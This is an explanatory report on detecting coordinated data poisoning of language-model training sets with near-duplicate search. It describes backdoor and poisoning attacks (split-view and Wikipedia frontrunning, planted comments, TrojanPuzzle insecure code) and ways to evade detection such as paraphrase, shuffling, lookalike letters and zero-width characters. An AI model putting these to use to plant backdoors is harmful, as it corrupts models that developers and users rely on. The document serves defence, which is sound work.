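# Near-duplicate detection as a defence against coordinated data injection into training sets

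## What is coordinated data injection, and why does it leave near-copies?

Near-duplicate detection means searching a large collection for texts that match except for small edits. People who build language models routinely run it over their training data, mostly to avoid training on the same page many times. It could also serve as a security measure. Someone who wants to change what a model learns can plant texts in its training data, and if those texts come from one template, they will resemble each other more than texts by unconnected writers do.

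A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and code assistants, learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of it beforehand. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim an already trained, corrupted model. Comparing texts helps only against data poisoning, because there the victim has the planted text and trains the model.

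A *poison sample* is a single planted training text. Many attackers use such samples to create a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*. Early attackers added a meaningless string such as "cf" to some training examples and changed the labels on those examples. The trained model then gave the attacker's answer whenever the input contained "cf" and behaved normally otherwise, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for instance when a company wants chatbots to prefer its cars. *Coordinated injection* is poisoning in which one actor, or several acting together, plants many related texts, often through several accounts or sites.

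### How outside text gets into a training set

For years, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could get data into a training set, and studied how much damage it would do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get data in at all, and found two cheap ways. In one, which they called split-view poisoning, the attacker exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. The attacker buys a lapsed domain on the list and can then serve any content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers estimated that it would cost $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images each.

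Their other attack, frontrunning, exploits the predictable timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but model developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before the program reaches it, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later reverts it. From past snapshots and reversion times, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way, leaving aside rate limits and bans. They made no malicious edits. They also searched two image sets for signs of earlier lapsed-domain attacks and found none.

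Other kinds of training data are just as open. Code models are trained on public repositories, where anyone can make an account and publish. Developers collect example questions and answers from volunteers, and some train on their users' conversations and ratings. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post inflammatory tweets.

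Some attacks have become slightly harder since 2023, because the maintainers of six image sets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. But a hash helps only where a trusted first copy exists, and Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages behind most open training sets, has none. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint guidance (announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance, IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), treats both of the 2023 attacks as viable threats and warns that crawled data has no trusted curator who could spot malicious edits.

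There has also been at least one open attempt. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect poisoned text in bulk. Futurism wrote that, at a large enough scale, the effort could "in theory" hurt the AI industry.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of such text would reach a model through comment sections, using bot campaigns on social media as an analogy. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. Rather than post on live sites, they swapped planted question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, into saved copies of the pages and ran those through the processing steps of Dolma 3, an open training set. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried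 one passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. The 3.4% probably overstates how many pages an attacker could use, since many sites screen comments. Even so, 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

Graf and colleagues also ran a deduplication filter, which looks for groups of duplicate documents and removes the extra copies. It made no difference to how many planted comments survived, probably because it compares whole documents, and two different news articles are still different when both contain the same 37-word comment.

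### Why planted texts resemble each other

Coordinated injection leaves near-copies partly because of the volume it requires. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final set (a number that researchers have found sufficient for a backdoor) has to post on roughly 190,000 pages. That is too many comments to write by hand, but a template with a few slots to fill takes little effort to make, and a script can do the posting.

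Repetition also strengthens what the model learns, at least up to a point. In a second experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short exchanges by hand, each with a different reason for the preference, and used 40 of them as poison. They set the poison's share of all training tokens (word pieces) at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the 40 exchanges were repeated to fill between 520,000 and 52 million tokens. If one exchange runs to about 50 tokens, each appeared in training some 260 times at the lowest share and 26,000 times at the highest.

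An unpoisoned model of that size preferred the attacker's company in 52.5% of test comparisons, close to chance. The lowest dose raised this to 63.7%. The middle dose, with ten times the repetition, raised it to 71.2%, but another tenfold increase, to the highest dose, raised it only to 71.5%. An attacker therefore has a reason to repeat the material hundreds or thousands of times, but not indefinitely. Later training on clean chat and safety data removed most of the poisoning's effect, leaving 2 to 3 percentage points.

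Some attacks produce overlap by design. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes one that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text. The attacker writes several poison samples around each fragment of the protected work, so the same short runs of words recur across samples. The paper's prototype defence, ParrotTrap, looks for these repeats.

### TrojanPuzzle

An attack on code assistants shows in more detail where near-copies come from. In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model suggest insecure code. One of their four targets was Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications. Flask programmers normally display a page by calling `render_template`, which by default neutralises any HTML in a visitor's input. The researchers wanted the model to suggest `jinja2.Template().render()`, which skips that protection and leaves the site open to malicious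 scripts. The other three targets involved careless file access, unsafe loading of data, and database queries that a visitor could tamper with.

They compared three ways of writing the poison. Simple, the plain attack from earlier work by Schuster and colleagues, takes a real file and replaces the safe call with the unsafe one. A standard code scanner caught every such file in the Flask case. Covert puts the whole altered file inside a docstring, a block of descriptive text that Python does not execute and scanners usually skip. A defender could still search for the unsafe call as a string of characters, and TrojanPuzzle is meant to defeat that search too. In each copy of the file, it replaces the word "render" in the unsafe call with a random word and puts the same word in an import line near the top, where a program names the tools it will use. The model learns from many such copies to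 reuse the word from the import line in the call. Over 98% of the relevant real files have an import line that contains "render", so when a programmer writes such a line, the model completes the unsafe call.

For each target, the researchers made 16 copies of each of 10 base files, giving 160 poison files in a training set of 80,000 Python files, or 0.2%. They fine-tuned (further trained) CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter code model, on this set. To measure success, they held back 40 real files per target, cut each off just before the safe call, and asked the model to continue. Their metric, attack@10, is the share of these prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the attacker's code. They sampled at three settings of randomness and reported the best. The table gives averages over the four targets and three passes through the data, always with the same 160 poison files.

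| Attack | Where the unsafe code sits | 80,000 files | 160,000 files | 80,000 files, 2.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | in working code | 41.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| Covert | in a docstring | 41.25% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | in a docstring, with a word concealed | 20.42% | 20.0% | 18.54% |

Before any poisoning, the smaller model produced the unsafe code for 12.5% of prompts on file access, 2.5% on database queries and none on the other two, an average of just under 4%. Poisoning therefore caused most of the effect in the table.

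TrojanPuzzle needs the copies because the model can only learn the substitution by seeing the same file with different words in the slot. Simple and Covert do not need them, but Aghakhani and colleagues duplicated those samples 16 times to keep the comparison fair. They remark that a real attacker might do better with more base files than with more duplicates. An exact-match filter would have cut the Simple and Covert sets from 160 files to 10. The researchers removed duplicates from their GitHub collection, but only before adding the poison. They suggest that near-duplicate filtering is a possible defence and that random comment lines would get around it, but they tested neither claim.

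Attackers may struggle to find more base files. The researchers drew their material from about two fifths of a collection of 614,901 files, and only 88 files in that part used the safe file-access function that one of the attacks required. After 40 were set aside for testing, 48 remained, so producing 160 poison files from that pool meant reusing originals. Flask pages were more common, with 1,345 files. But a real attacker can search all of GitHub and can now ask a language model to write new base files, so scarcity is probably less of a constraint than it was in 2023.

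*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned data, argues that making poison samples more diverse makes each one somewhat less effective. This argument is about similarity between the numerical representations that a neural network computes. It may not apply to wording, since two sentences can make the same point with almost no words in common.

### Alarm and filter

Texts that one actor makes from one template resemble each other more than independently written texts do. A defender who finds an unexplained group of near-copies in a training set may therefore have found an injection.

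How good the comparison has to be depends on whether the defender uses it as an alarm or as a filter. An alarm only has to show that an injection has happened. A single matching pair can be enough, because a person can read the two texts, look up who posted them and search for the rest. A filter has to remove the injected texts before training, and any it misses stay in the data. Suppose a defender finds 100 of the 160 TrojanPuzzle files. That is more than enough to raise an alarm, but filtering out those 100 would leave 60 in the training data. Even a filter that finds all 160 leaves ten if it keeps one file from each group of copies.

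Mistakes also have different consequences. A false alarm wastes a few hours of someone's time, whereas a false match in an automatic filter deletes legitimate text. Legitimate text is often repeated, as with licence notices, press releases, song lyrics and code copied between projects.

Developers already run deduplication at scale, but for other reasons. Repeated text wastes computing time and lowers the quality of the data, and a model that sees a passage often enough may memorise it and reproduce it word for word. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical use, removing exact copies and near-copies to limit repetition and keep test questions out of the training data. Such a filter may well remove part of an injection by accident, but developers won't notice unless they examine the removed text, which they ordinarily have no reason to do.

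Official advice has not treated copies as a warning sign either. The joint guidance that IC3 published mentions duplication alongside unintentional data errors. For crawled data, it recommends checking for consensus. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This is reasonable against an attacker who controls one or two domains, but it can backfire against coordinated injection, in which the attacker tries to get the same text onto many sites. Whether repetition should reassure or worry a developer depends on whether the sites are independent, which the developer cannot determine from the text alone.

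## How is the similarity of two texts measured?

Whether a defender wants an alarm or a filter, the search for near-copies starts with a score for how alike two texts are. Several scores are in common use, and they count different things. A pair can look like an obvious copy on one score and like two unrelated texts on another. Two made-up sentences, of the kind a template with slots might produce, show how far apart the scores can be:

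- Acme cloud is the safest place to store patient records
- Acme cloud is the cheapest place to store patient data

### The sequence-matching ratio

In the programming language Python, the text-comparison module difflib computes the sequence-matching ratio with `SequenceMatcher`. According to its documentation, the method is similar to, but slightly more elaborate than, an algorithm by John Ratcliff and John Obershelp. Ratcliff and Metzener explain in *Pattern Matching* (1988) that the Ratcliff-Obershelp algorithm dates from 1983 and began in educational software. Such programs often used only multiple-choice questions because they could recognise an answer only if it matched character for character.

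The method works like this:

1. Find the longest unbroken run of items that occurs in both texts.
2. Look at what lies to the left of that run in both texts, and find the longest common run there. Do the same on the right.
3. Keep going with the smaller and smaller pieces until no pair of pieces has anything in common.
4. Add up the lengths of all the runs to get M, the number of matched items. The ratio is 2M/T, where T is the combined length of both texts.

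Ratcliff and Metzener illustrate it with "Pennsylvania" and the misspelling "Pencilvaneya". The longest common run is the four letters "lvan". The pieces to its right, "ia" and "eya", share an "a". The pieces to its left, "Pennsy" and "Penci", share "Pen", and the leftovers "nsy" and "ci" share nothing. That makes M = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. Each word has 12 letters, so the ratio is 16/24, or 0.67.

The items can be characters, words or whole lines, and the choice affects the score. With words as items, the Acme sentences have two common runs, "Acme cloud is the" and "place to store patient". Eight of the ten words in each sentence match, so the ratio is 16/20 = 0.80. With characters as items, the ratio rises to 0.86, partly because "safest" and "cheapest" both end in "est".

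The score can also depend on which text comes first. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in that order and 0.5 in the other. The words share no pair of adjacent letters, so every common run is one letter long, and the program breaks the tie by taking the run that starts earliest in the first text. If "tide" comes first, the program picks the "t", which is the first letter of "tide" and the last of "diet", leaving nothing to compare on either side. If "diet" comes first, it picks the "d" and can still match the "e" to the right. Long near-copies usually have one long run that the program picks in either order, so the effect should be small for them, but a pair close to the threshold (the score at or above which the defender flags a pair) could be flagged in one order and not the other.

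### Running time and shortcuts

This kind of comparison can be slow. Python's *Source code for difflib* shows that the program goes through the first text item by item and looks up every position where the same item occurs in the second. If two texts have 300 spaces each, the spaces alone produce 90,000 pairings on the first pass. According to Python's documentation, running time grows in proportion to length at best and with the square of the length at worst. In a post on Python's discussion forum, *Improvement on current difflib.SequenceMatcher algorithm*, a developer timed worst cases at 10.6 seconds for 10,000 items and about an hour and a half for 100,000. Ordinary documents take much less time than that, and comparing words is faster than comparing characters because there are fewer items and fewer coincidental matches.

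Almost all pairs in a training set are unrelated, so it pays to rule them out before doing the full calculation. `SequenceMatcher` has two shortcuts for this, and neither can come out lower than the true ratio:

- `real_quick_ratio` uses only the lengths, because there can't be more matches than there are items in the shorter text.
- `quick_ratio` counts the items that both texts contain, regardless of order.

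If either shortcut gives a score below the threshold, the true ratio must be below it too. With a threshold of 0.8, the length test rules out every pair in which one text is less than two thirds as long as the other. `quick_ratio` should rule out many more pairs when the items are words. It rules out few others when the items are characters, because English texts of similar length contain roughly similar numbers of each letter.

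The program builds an index of the second text and can reuse it across comparisons, so a defender comparing one suspicious text with a million others can also save time by passing the suspicious text as the second argument.

### The automatic junk rule

By default, `SequenceMatcher` applies a rule that can ruin a search for near-copies. If the second text has at least 200 items, the program treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of it as "popular" and won't start a match from that item. The rule is meant for comparing program files line by line, since these may contain hundreds of identical lines, such as `return NULL;`, which take a long time to pair up.

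The rule matters when texts are compared character by character, because most of the common letters in English exceed 1%. In a bug report, the Python user Jonathan (2022) compared two copies of a paragraph of about 590 characters. They were identical except that one began with the word "UNIQUESTRING" and the other ended with it. The ratio was 0.024 with the rule on and about 0.98 with it off.

Tim Peters, who wrote difflib, explained that the rule had classed 20 characters as popular, including the space and nearly all the common lower-case letters, and that this had split the paragraph into tiny pieces. The longest common piece left was "QUESTR", from the middle of the added word, so the program matched that first. Because the word was at the start of one text and the end of the other, the match left almost nothing on either side to compare, and the program never compared the paragraph itself.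 In one of Python's own tests, a string of 200 identical letters and the same string with one extra letter in front score 0 with the rule on and 0.9975 with it off.

Peters wrote that the rule should have been off by default, but that changing the default now would alter the output of too many working programs. Anyone comparing characters has to set `autojunk=False` by hand. Python's newer documentation also recommends considering this, and notes that the program checks only the second text for popular items, which is another reason swapping the texts can change the score.

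This failure is easy to miss when searching for an injection, because the search returns fewer matches without any warning. Copies of a 300-character template may score close to zero, even though copies of a 150-character template are scored correctly. Comparing `ratio` with `quick_ratio`, which ignores the junk rule, can help reveal the problem. In Jonathan's output, `quick_ratio` gave 0.998 for a pair that `ratio` scored at 0.024. A gap that wide means either that the texts contain the same material in a different order or that the junk rule has affected the `ratio` score.

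The rule does less damage when the items are words. "The" and "to" become popular in a longer text, but a match that starts from a rarer word can still extend across them. The rule is still worth switching off if time allows, because in a text of exactly 200 words, four uses of a word are enough to make it popular, and an advertiser's planted text may well use the brand name that often.

### Edit similarity

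Edit similarity starts from the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, where a change means inserting, deleting or replacing a single item. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, define it as:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

Turning one Acme sentence into the other takes two replacements in ten words, so the edit similarity is 0.80, the same as the word-level ratio. The two measures always agree when texts of equal length differ only in a few replaced words, but they give different scores when text is added. If one text is a copy of the other followed by an equal amount of new material, the ratio is 0.67 and the edit similarity is 0.50.

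Edit similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two texts, because it uses the smallest possible number of edits. `SequenceMatcher` instead takes the longest matching run at each step and may miss a better overall alignment. Its documentation describes this as a deliberate choice to produce matches that "look right" to people. The time needed to compute edit similarity grows with the square of the text length in the worst case, so it is too slow to run on every pair in a large collection. Lee and colleagues used it only to confirm pairs that a faster method had already picked out.

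### Jaccard similarity

That faster method rests on shingles, runs of n consecutive words or characters. The program turns each text into the set of its shingles and divides the number that both texts contain by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each Acme sentence has eight three-word shingles. Four occur in both sentences: "Acme cloud is", "cloud is the", "place to store" and "to store patient". There are 12 distinct shingles, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/12 = 0.33, while the same pair scores 0.80 on the other two measures. The Jaccard score is lower because replacing a word changes every shingle that contains it, and "safest" is in three.

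The similarity score depends heavily on the length of the shingle. The Acme sentences share 8 of 12 single words (0.67), 6 of 12 two-word shingles (0.50), 2 of 12 four-word shingles (0.17), and no five-word shingles. Lee and colleagues used five-word shingles, which suit whole web pages well enough but would give these two sentences a similarity of zero, even though any reader would recognise them as one template.

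Longer texts can have the same problem. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues collected 27,210 articles from American newspapers of 1920 to 1977, when local papers reprinted stories from news agencies. Annotators identified by hand which articles came from the same original. In the test set, pairs from the same original had an average Jaccard similarity of only 30% on three-word shingles and 23% on five-word shingles, and 19% of them shared no run of ten words. Some of the noise came from abridgement, and some from errors in converting scanned pages to text. Freshly posted web text has no scanning errors, so copies made from a template should score higher than this. But abridgement is still relevant, because an attacker could easily automate it.

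Jaccard similarity ignores how often a shingle occurs, which is useful when an attacker repeats the same text. If an attacker posts a 100-word comment once on one page and five times in a row on another, the sequence-matching ratio between the two is only 0.33, because most of the longer text has no match in the shorter one. The Jaccard similarity is 0.98, because the repeats add only two distinct shingles, which straddle each join.

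### Cosine similarity

For cosine similarity, the program represents each text as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. The Acme sentences share eight words, each used once, and score 8/10 = 0.80. A common refinement gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so that two texts don't look alike just because both contain "is", "the" and "to". If those three words get a weight of zero and the rest stay equal, the Acme score drops to 5/7 = 0.71. Both versions ignore word order.

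The numbers can also come from an embedding, a list that a neural network produces for a text, after training that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that has few words in common with the original. However, similar meaning is not the same thing as common origin. Two reporters who cover the same fire independently will produce articles with similar embeddings. When Silcock and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model to group their newspaper articles, it scored 70 for agreement with the human grouping, on a scale where 100 is perfect and random grouping gets about 0. Plain three-word shingles scored 75. (A model that they trained specifically to recognise reprints did much better.)

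Embedding models also have a limited input length. Silcock and colleagues used one that averages over only the first 512 tokens of each article, so a comment planted underneath a long article would not affect the score.

### What each measure misses

The table compares four measures on some edits that an attacker might make. The items are words in every row. The figures are calculated from the definitions and, except in the Acme row, assume a 100-word original with no repeated words and edits that introduce only words found nowhere else. Real texts share common words, so actual scores would be somewhat higher.

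| Change | Sequence-matching ratio | Edit similarity | Jaccard, three-word shingles | Cosine, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme pair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Ten scattered words replaced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| First and second half swapped | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 new words added at the end | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Whole text pasted into 900 other words | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

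Swapping the two halves produces the widest spread of scores. Edit similarity drops to zero, because moving 50 words takes at least 100 edits, 50 to delete them and 50 to insert them elsewhere. The sequence-matching ratio counts only one half as matching. Jaccard loses only the shingles that straddle the join. Shuffling the sentences of a template would therefore help an attacker evade the measures that respect order much more than it would help against shingles, while scattering synonyms would have the opposite effect.

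Surrounding a shared passage with unrelated text lowers every similarity score, and a short shared passage in a long page barely affects the score. Two unrelated 1,000-word articles that contain the same planted comment, as in Graf and colleagues' experiment, have a sequence-matching ratio of about 0.04 and a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02.

One remedy is to look only for the shared run of text. Lee and colleagues did this with a method that finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one place. In C4, a cleaned set of 360 million web pages, it found a 61-word sentence about wedding design that occurred more than 60,000 times. However, the method cannot match texts shorter than 50 tokens, even if they are identical, and 90% of the texts in a collection of single sentences from news commentary were that short. The comments of Graf and colleagues average about 50 tokens,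 so many would probably be too short as well.

A thorough paraphrase shares only common words and names with the original, so comparing shingles finds almost no overlap. A translation into another language is even harder to detect. Of the measures here, only an embedding model trained on both languages has much chance of matching the two texts.

Because the scores differ so much, a threshold chosen for one measure can't be reused for another. A threshold of 0.8 allows 20 replaced words in a 100-word text under the sequence-matching ratio, but only two under Jaccard similarity on five-word shingles if the replaced words are far enough apart. Lee and colleagues print several pairs from C4 whose edit similarity is almost exactly 0.8, including two versions of an arithmetic question of the kind that websites use to keep out bots. One contains 8 + 8 and the other 7 + 1, followed by the same instructions.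 When the printed versions are split at spaces, their edit similarity is 0.80, but their Jaccard similarity on five-word shingles is only 0.58.

### Cleaning the texts first

A program can treat two texts as different even when they look the same to a reader. Defenders therefore usually normalize texts before comparing them, rewriting them in a standard form so that trivial differences don't count. The simplest step is to ignore case, and a comment in Ratcliff and Metzener's 1988 code advises converting both strings to capitals.

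Punctuation and spacing can greatly affect measured similarity when a program splits text at spaces. Such a program treats "1979" and "1979," as different words. Lee and colleagues found two versions of a news sentence that differ only in a comma and some spacing, yet their Jaccard similarity on five-word shingles is below 0.4. The versions become identical once the program strips punctuation and evens out the spacing.

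Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, creates subtler differences. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode's normal forms reconcile the two, but they don't help with a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", or with invisible zero-width characters in the middle of a word. An attacker could use either to make every copy of a word look new. A defender has to map lookalike letters to one form and delete invisible characters as separate steps.

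Markup can raise or lower the similarity score. The tags, menus and cookie notices on web pages make unrelated pages from one site look similar and make the same text on two sites look different. Lee and colleagues' Wikipedia data marks the start of each article, section and paragraph. One pair of near-duplicates in it is two pages about different categories of the same television award, which share those markers and a stock introductory sentence.

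Normalization can also go too far. Replacing all numbers with a placeholder would expose texts built from one template that differ only in their prices, but it would also make thousands of legitimate sports results and weather reports look like duplicates. Removing indentation from Python code can make programs that do different things look identical. It's safer to compare normalized copies and keep the originals, so that a person checking a match can see what the texts contained.

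### Prompts, responses or whole records

With fine-tuning data, the defender also has to decide which parts of each record to compare. A record typically has a prompt, which is the user's question or instruction, and a response that the model should learn to give. Many records also start with a standing instruction that is the same throughout the dataset.

Comparing whole records is simplest, but an instruction shared across records can dominate the similarity score. If the instruction is 200 words long and each record adds 50 words of its own, two records with nothing else in common still score 0.80 on the sequence-matching ratio. Removing the shared instruction before comparing avoids this.

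The opposite problem arises when an attacker wants one fixed response to many different prompts. Suppose each record pairs a different 90-word prompt with the same ten-word recommendation. The ratio is about 0.10 for whole records and 1 for the responses alone. If the attacker wanted a model to give many different bad answers to one question, the repeated text would be in the prompts instead.

Comparing prompts and responses separately produces more false matches, though. Legitimate responses are often short and identical, such as "Yes" or a standard refusal. Legitimate prompts also repeat. Silcock and colleagues found only 83 distinct texts in a set of 4,848 records from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, because many questions refer to the same passage. That harmless dataset would look like a large injection if only prompts were compared.

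It therefore makes sense to score prompts and responses separately, then consider them together. Different prompts with the same long, specific response deserve a closer look, as do near-identical prompts from accounts with no obvious connection, but identical one-word answers don't. This advice is based on how the measures work. Lee and colleagues and Silcock and colleagues developed their methods mainly on web pages and news articles, and did not test them on planted fine-tuning records.

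## What can a sample of pairs find, and at what cost?

A similarity score applies to two texts at a time, and N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many texts make about a hundred times as many pairs. A set of 100,000 texts contains about 5 billion pairs. At one millisecond per comparison, one processor core needs about 58 days to compare them all, and almost 16 years for a million texts. A defender can compare a sample of pairs instead, and the chance of finding an injection then depends mainly on the share of the data that the attacker planted.

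### How fast comparisons run

One millisecond per comparison is optimistic for Python's `SequenceMatcher`. The developer of difflib-fast, a package that computes the same ratio with a faster algorithm, timed several programs on a 12-core Apple computer, using functions from five Python projects that averaged about 1,100 to 2,100 characters. With the junk rule off, Python's version ran 15 to 77 comparisons a second. At that rate, 5 billion comparisons would take 2 to 11 years. CyDifflib, a compiled drop-in replacement for difflib, ran 184 to 1,314 a second, so a millisecond is about the best to expect from CyDifflib on texts of this length.

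Skipping pairs that can't match saves much more time. difflib-fast indexes each text once, rejects pairs that fail the length test or `quick_ratio`, and abandons a comparison as soon as the pair can no longer reach the threshold. In the developer's own tests on samples of 2,000 functions, with a threshold of 0.5 and all 12 cores in use, it processed 270,000 to 936,000 pairs a second. At those speeds, the 5 billion pairs among 100,000 short texts would take between one and a half and five hours, so a defender with that many texts may not need to sample at all. But a billion texts form about 500 million billion pairs, which would take some 17,000 years even at the highest speed.

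RapidFuzz, another compiled library, is faster still but computes different scores, based on counting edits. Its published benchmark uses strings of ten characters, which gives little idea of its speed on documents. For very long texts, a rewrite of difflib proposed in *Improvement on current `difflib.SequenceMatcher` algorithm* cut the worst-case time for 100,000 items from about an hour and a half to 31 seconds. This makes each comparison faster but doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

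### The chance of drawing two copies

Suppose an attacker has planted k near-copies among N texts. The defender picks n texts at random and compares every pair among them. On average the sample contains L = nk/N planted copies, and it needs at least two to produce a match. When the copies are a small part of the data, their number in the sample closely follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of drawing none is then e^(−L), and the chance of drawing exactly one is L × e^(−L). That leaves:

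chance of at least two copies = 1 − e^(−L)(1 + L)

With 100 copies among 100,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 contains one copy on average, and the chance of drawing two or more is 26%. A sample of 5,000 raises the chance to 96% but requires 12.5 million comparisons, which take about three and a half hours at a millisecond each. These percentages are calculated, not experimental results, and they assume that the measure flags every pair of planted copies.

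For a 95% chance, L has to be about 4.74. The defender therefore needs n = 4.74 N/k texts and about 11 (N/k)² comparisons. Both numbers depend only on the ratio of N to k, so finding 100 copies among 100,000 texts takes as many comparisons as finding 10,000 copies among 10 million.

The defender could also draw pairs at random from the whole collection. *Similarity Join Size Estimation using Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Lee, Ng and Shim, 2011) describes both approaches as simple ways to estimate how many similar pairs a database contains. The probability that a random pair consists of two planted copies is about (k/N)², so a 95% chance of finding such a pair requires about 3(N/k)² draws. The table shows how much work is needed for a 95% chance of detecting a single group of copies.

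| Planted share | Texts to sample | Comparisons within the sample | Time at 1 ms, one core | Random pairs needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 474 | 112,000 | 2 minutes | 30,000 |
| 0.2% | 2,400 | 2.8 million | 47 minutes | 750,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,700 | 11 million | 3 hours | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 47,000 | 1.1 billion | 13 days | 300 million |
| 250 in a billion | 19 million | 180 trillion | 5,700 years | 48 trillion |

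Checking random pairs takes only about a quarter as many comparisons as checking every pair in a sample of texts, because matches within a sample come in bunches. A sample with five copies has ten matching pairs, when one is enough to raise an alarm, while another sample of the same size may have none. But random pairs involve far more texts. At a planted share of 0.1%, the 3 million random pairs needed contain 6 million texts (counting repeats), against 4,700 in the sample. If the defender has to download and clean each text before comparing it, the sample may well take less work overall.

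A sample without matches also limits how large a group of copies is likely to be, but for a given sample size, the limit is looser in a larger set. If 5,000 texts sampled from 100,000 contain no match, the defender can be 95% confident that no group in the set has more than about 95 copies. For 5,000 texts sampled from a billion, that limit rises to about 950,000.

### Birthday tests and dataset audits

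The calculation is related to the birthday problem. Among 23 people, the chance that two have the same birthday is above 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this idea to test how varied an image generator's output is. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye. For two of the face generators they tested, a batch of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. They inferred that each could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces (400²).

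Arora and Zhang point out that a generator could make this inference wrong by producing one image 10% of the time and an enormous variety otherwise. A sample of 20 would then probably contain a duplicate (a 61% chance), even though the generator's range was huge. An item with far more copies than the rest is a nuisance in their setting, but a text like that is exactly what a defender wants to find.

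Their published formula needs correcting before a defender can use it, though. It gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−M²ρ/2N) on the chance of a match, where M is the sample size and ρ is the share of the output that falls on some set of N images. Both members of a matching pair have to come from that set, so ρ should be squared. The error hardly matters when ρ is close to 1, as it is for their generators, but with a planted share of 0.1% it would overstate the expected number of matches a thousandfold.

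The birthday argument works for near-copies as well as exact ones. *The power of unentanglement without destructive interference* (2026), a work of quantum complexity theory, proves a version for any symmetric relation between items, and "similar enough to flag" is such a relation. However, the proof requires a limit on how many partners each item can have, and a large group of copies may exceed any such limit. When matches are concentrated in such a group, the required sample is larger than an estimate based on the average number of matches.

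*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) uses the birthday problem to test programs that are supposed to choose at random among the solutions of a logical formula. The test compares the number of repeats in a sample with the number that random choice would produce. Theory doesn't give an expected number of matches for honest text, but a defender could compare the number in new data with the number in older, trusted data from the same source.

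Researchers already compare pairs within samples when they measure how repetitive a set of texts is. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares the summaries that six language models wrote of 500 news articles from each of two collections, with the articles sampled at random to keep the computation manageable. Comparing every pair among 500 texts takes about 125,000 comparisons. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) compares each of 300 generated documents with the other 299. Both papers report average similarity, which would be a poor way to detect injected near-duplicates, because one identical pair among 300 documents raises such an average by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defender needs to look at the closest pairs, as Arora and Zhang did.

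Finding exact copies doesn't require sampling. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) computed a hash of every document in several large collections and counted the hashes that occurred more than once, which takes time proportional to the number of documents. In LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, it found 1.25 billion documents in 342 million groups of identical text. Near-copies have different hashes, so this method misses them.

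Nobody in this work planted poison to see whether a sample would expose it, and Aghakhani and colleagues did not try near-duplicate filtering on their poison files. The detection rates have therefore been calculated but not tested.

### Very small planted shares

Sampling web-scale data is impractical for detecting a backdoor that needs only 250 poisoned texts. If a billion texts include 250 copies, a sample of 5,000 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least two. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would require 180 trillion comparisons, which would take about six years even at difflib-fast's highest speed.

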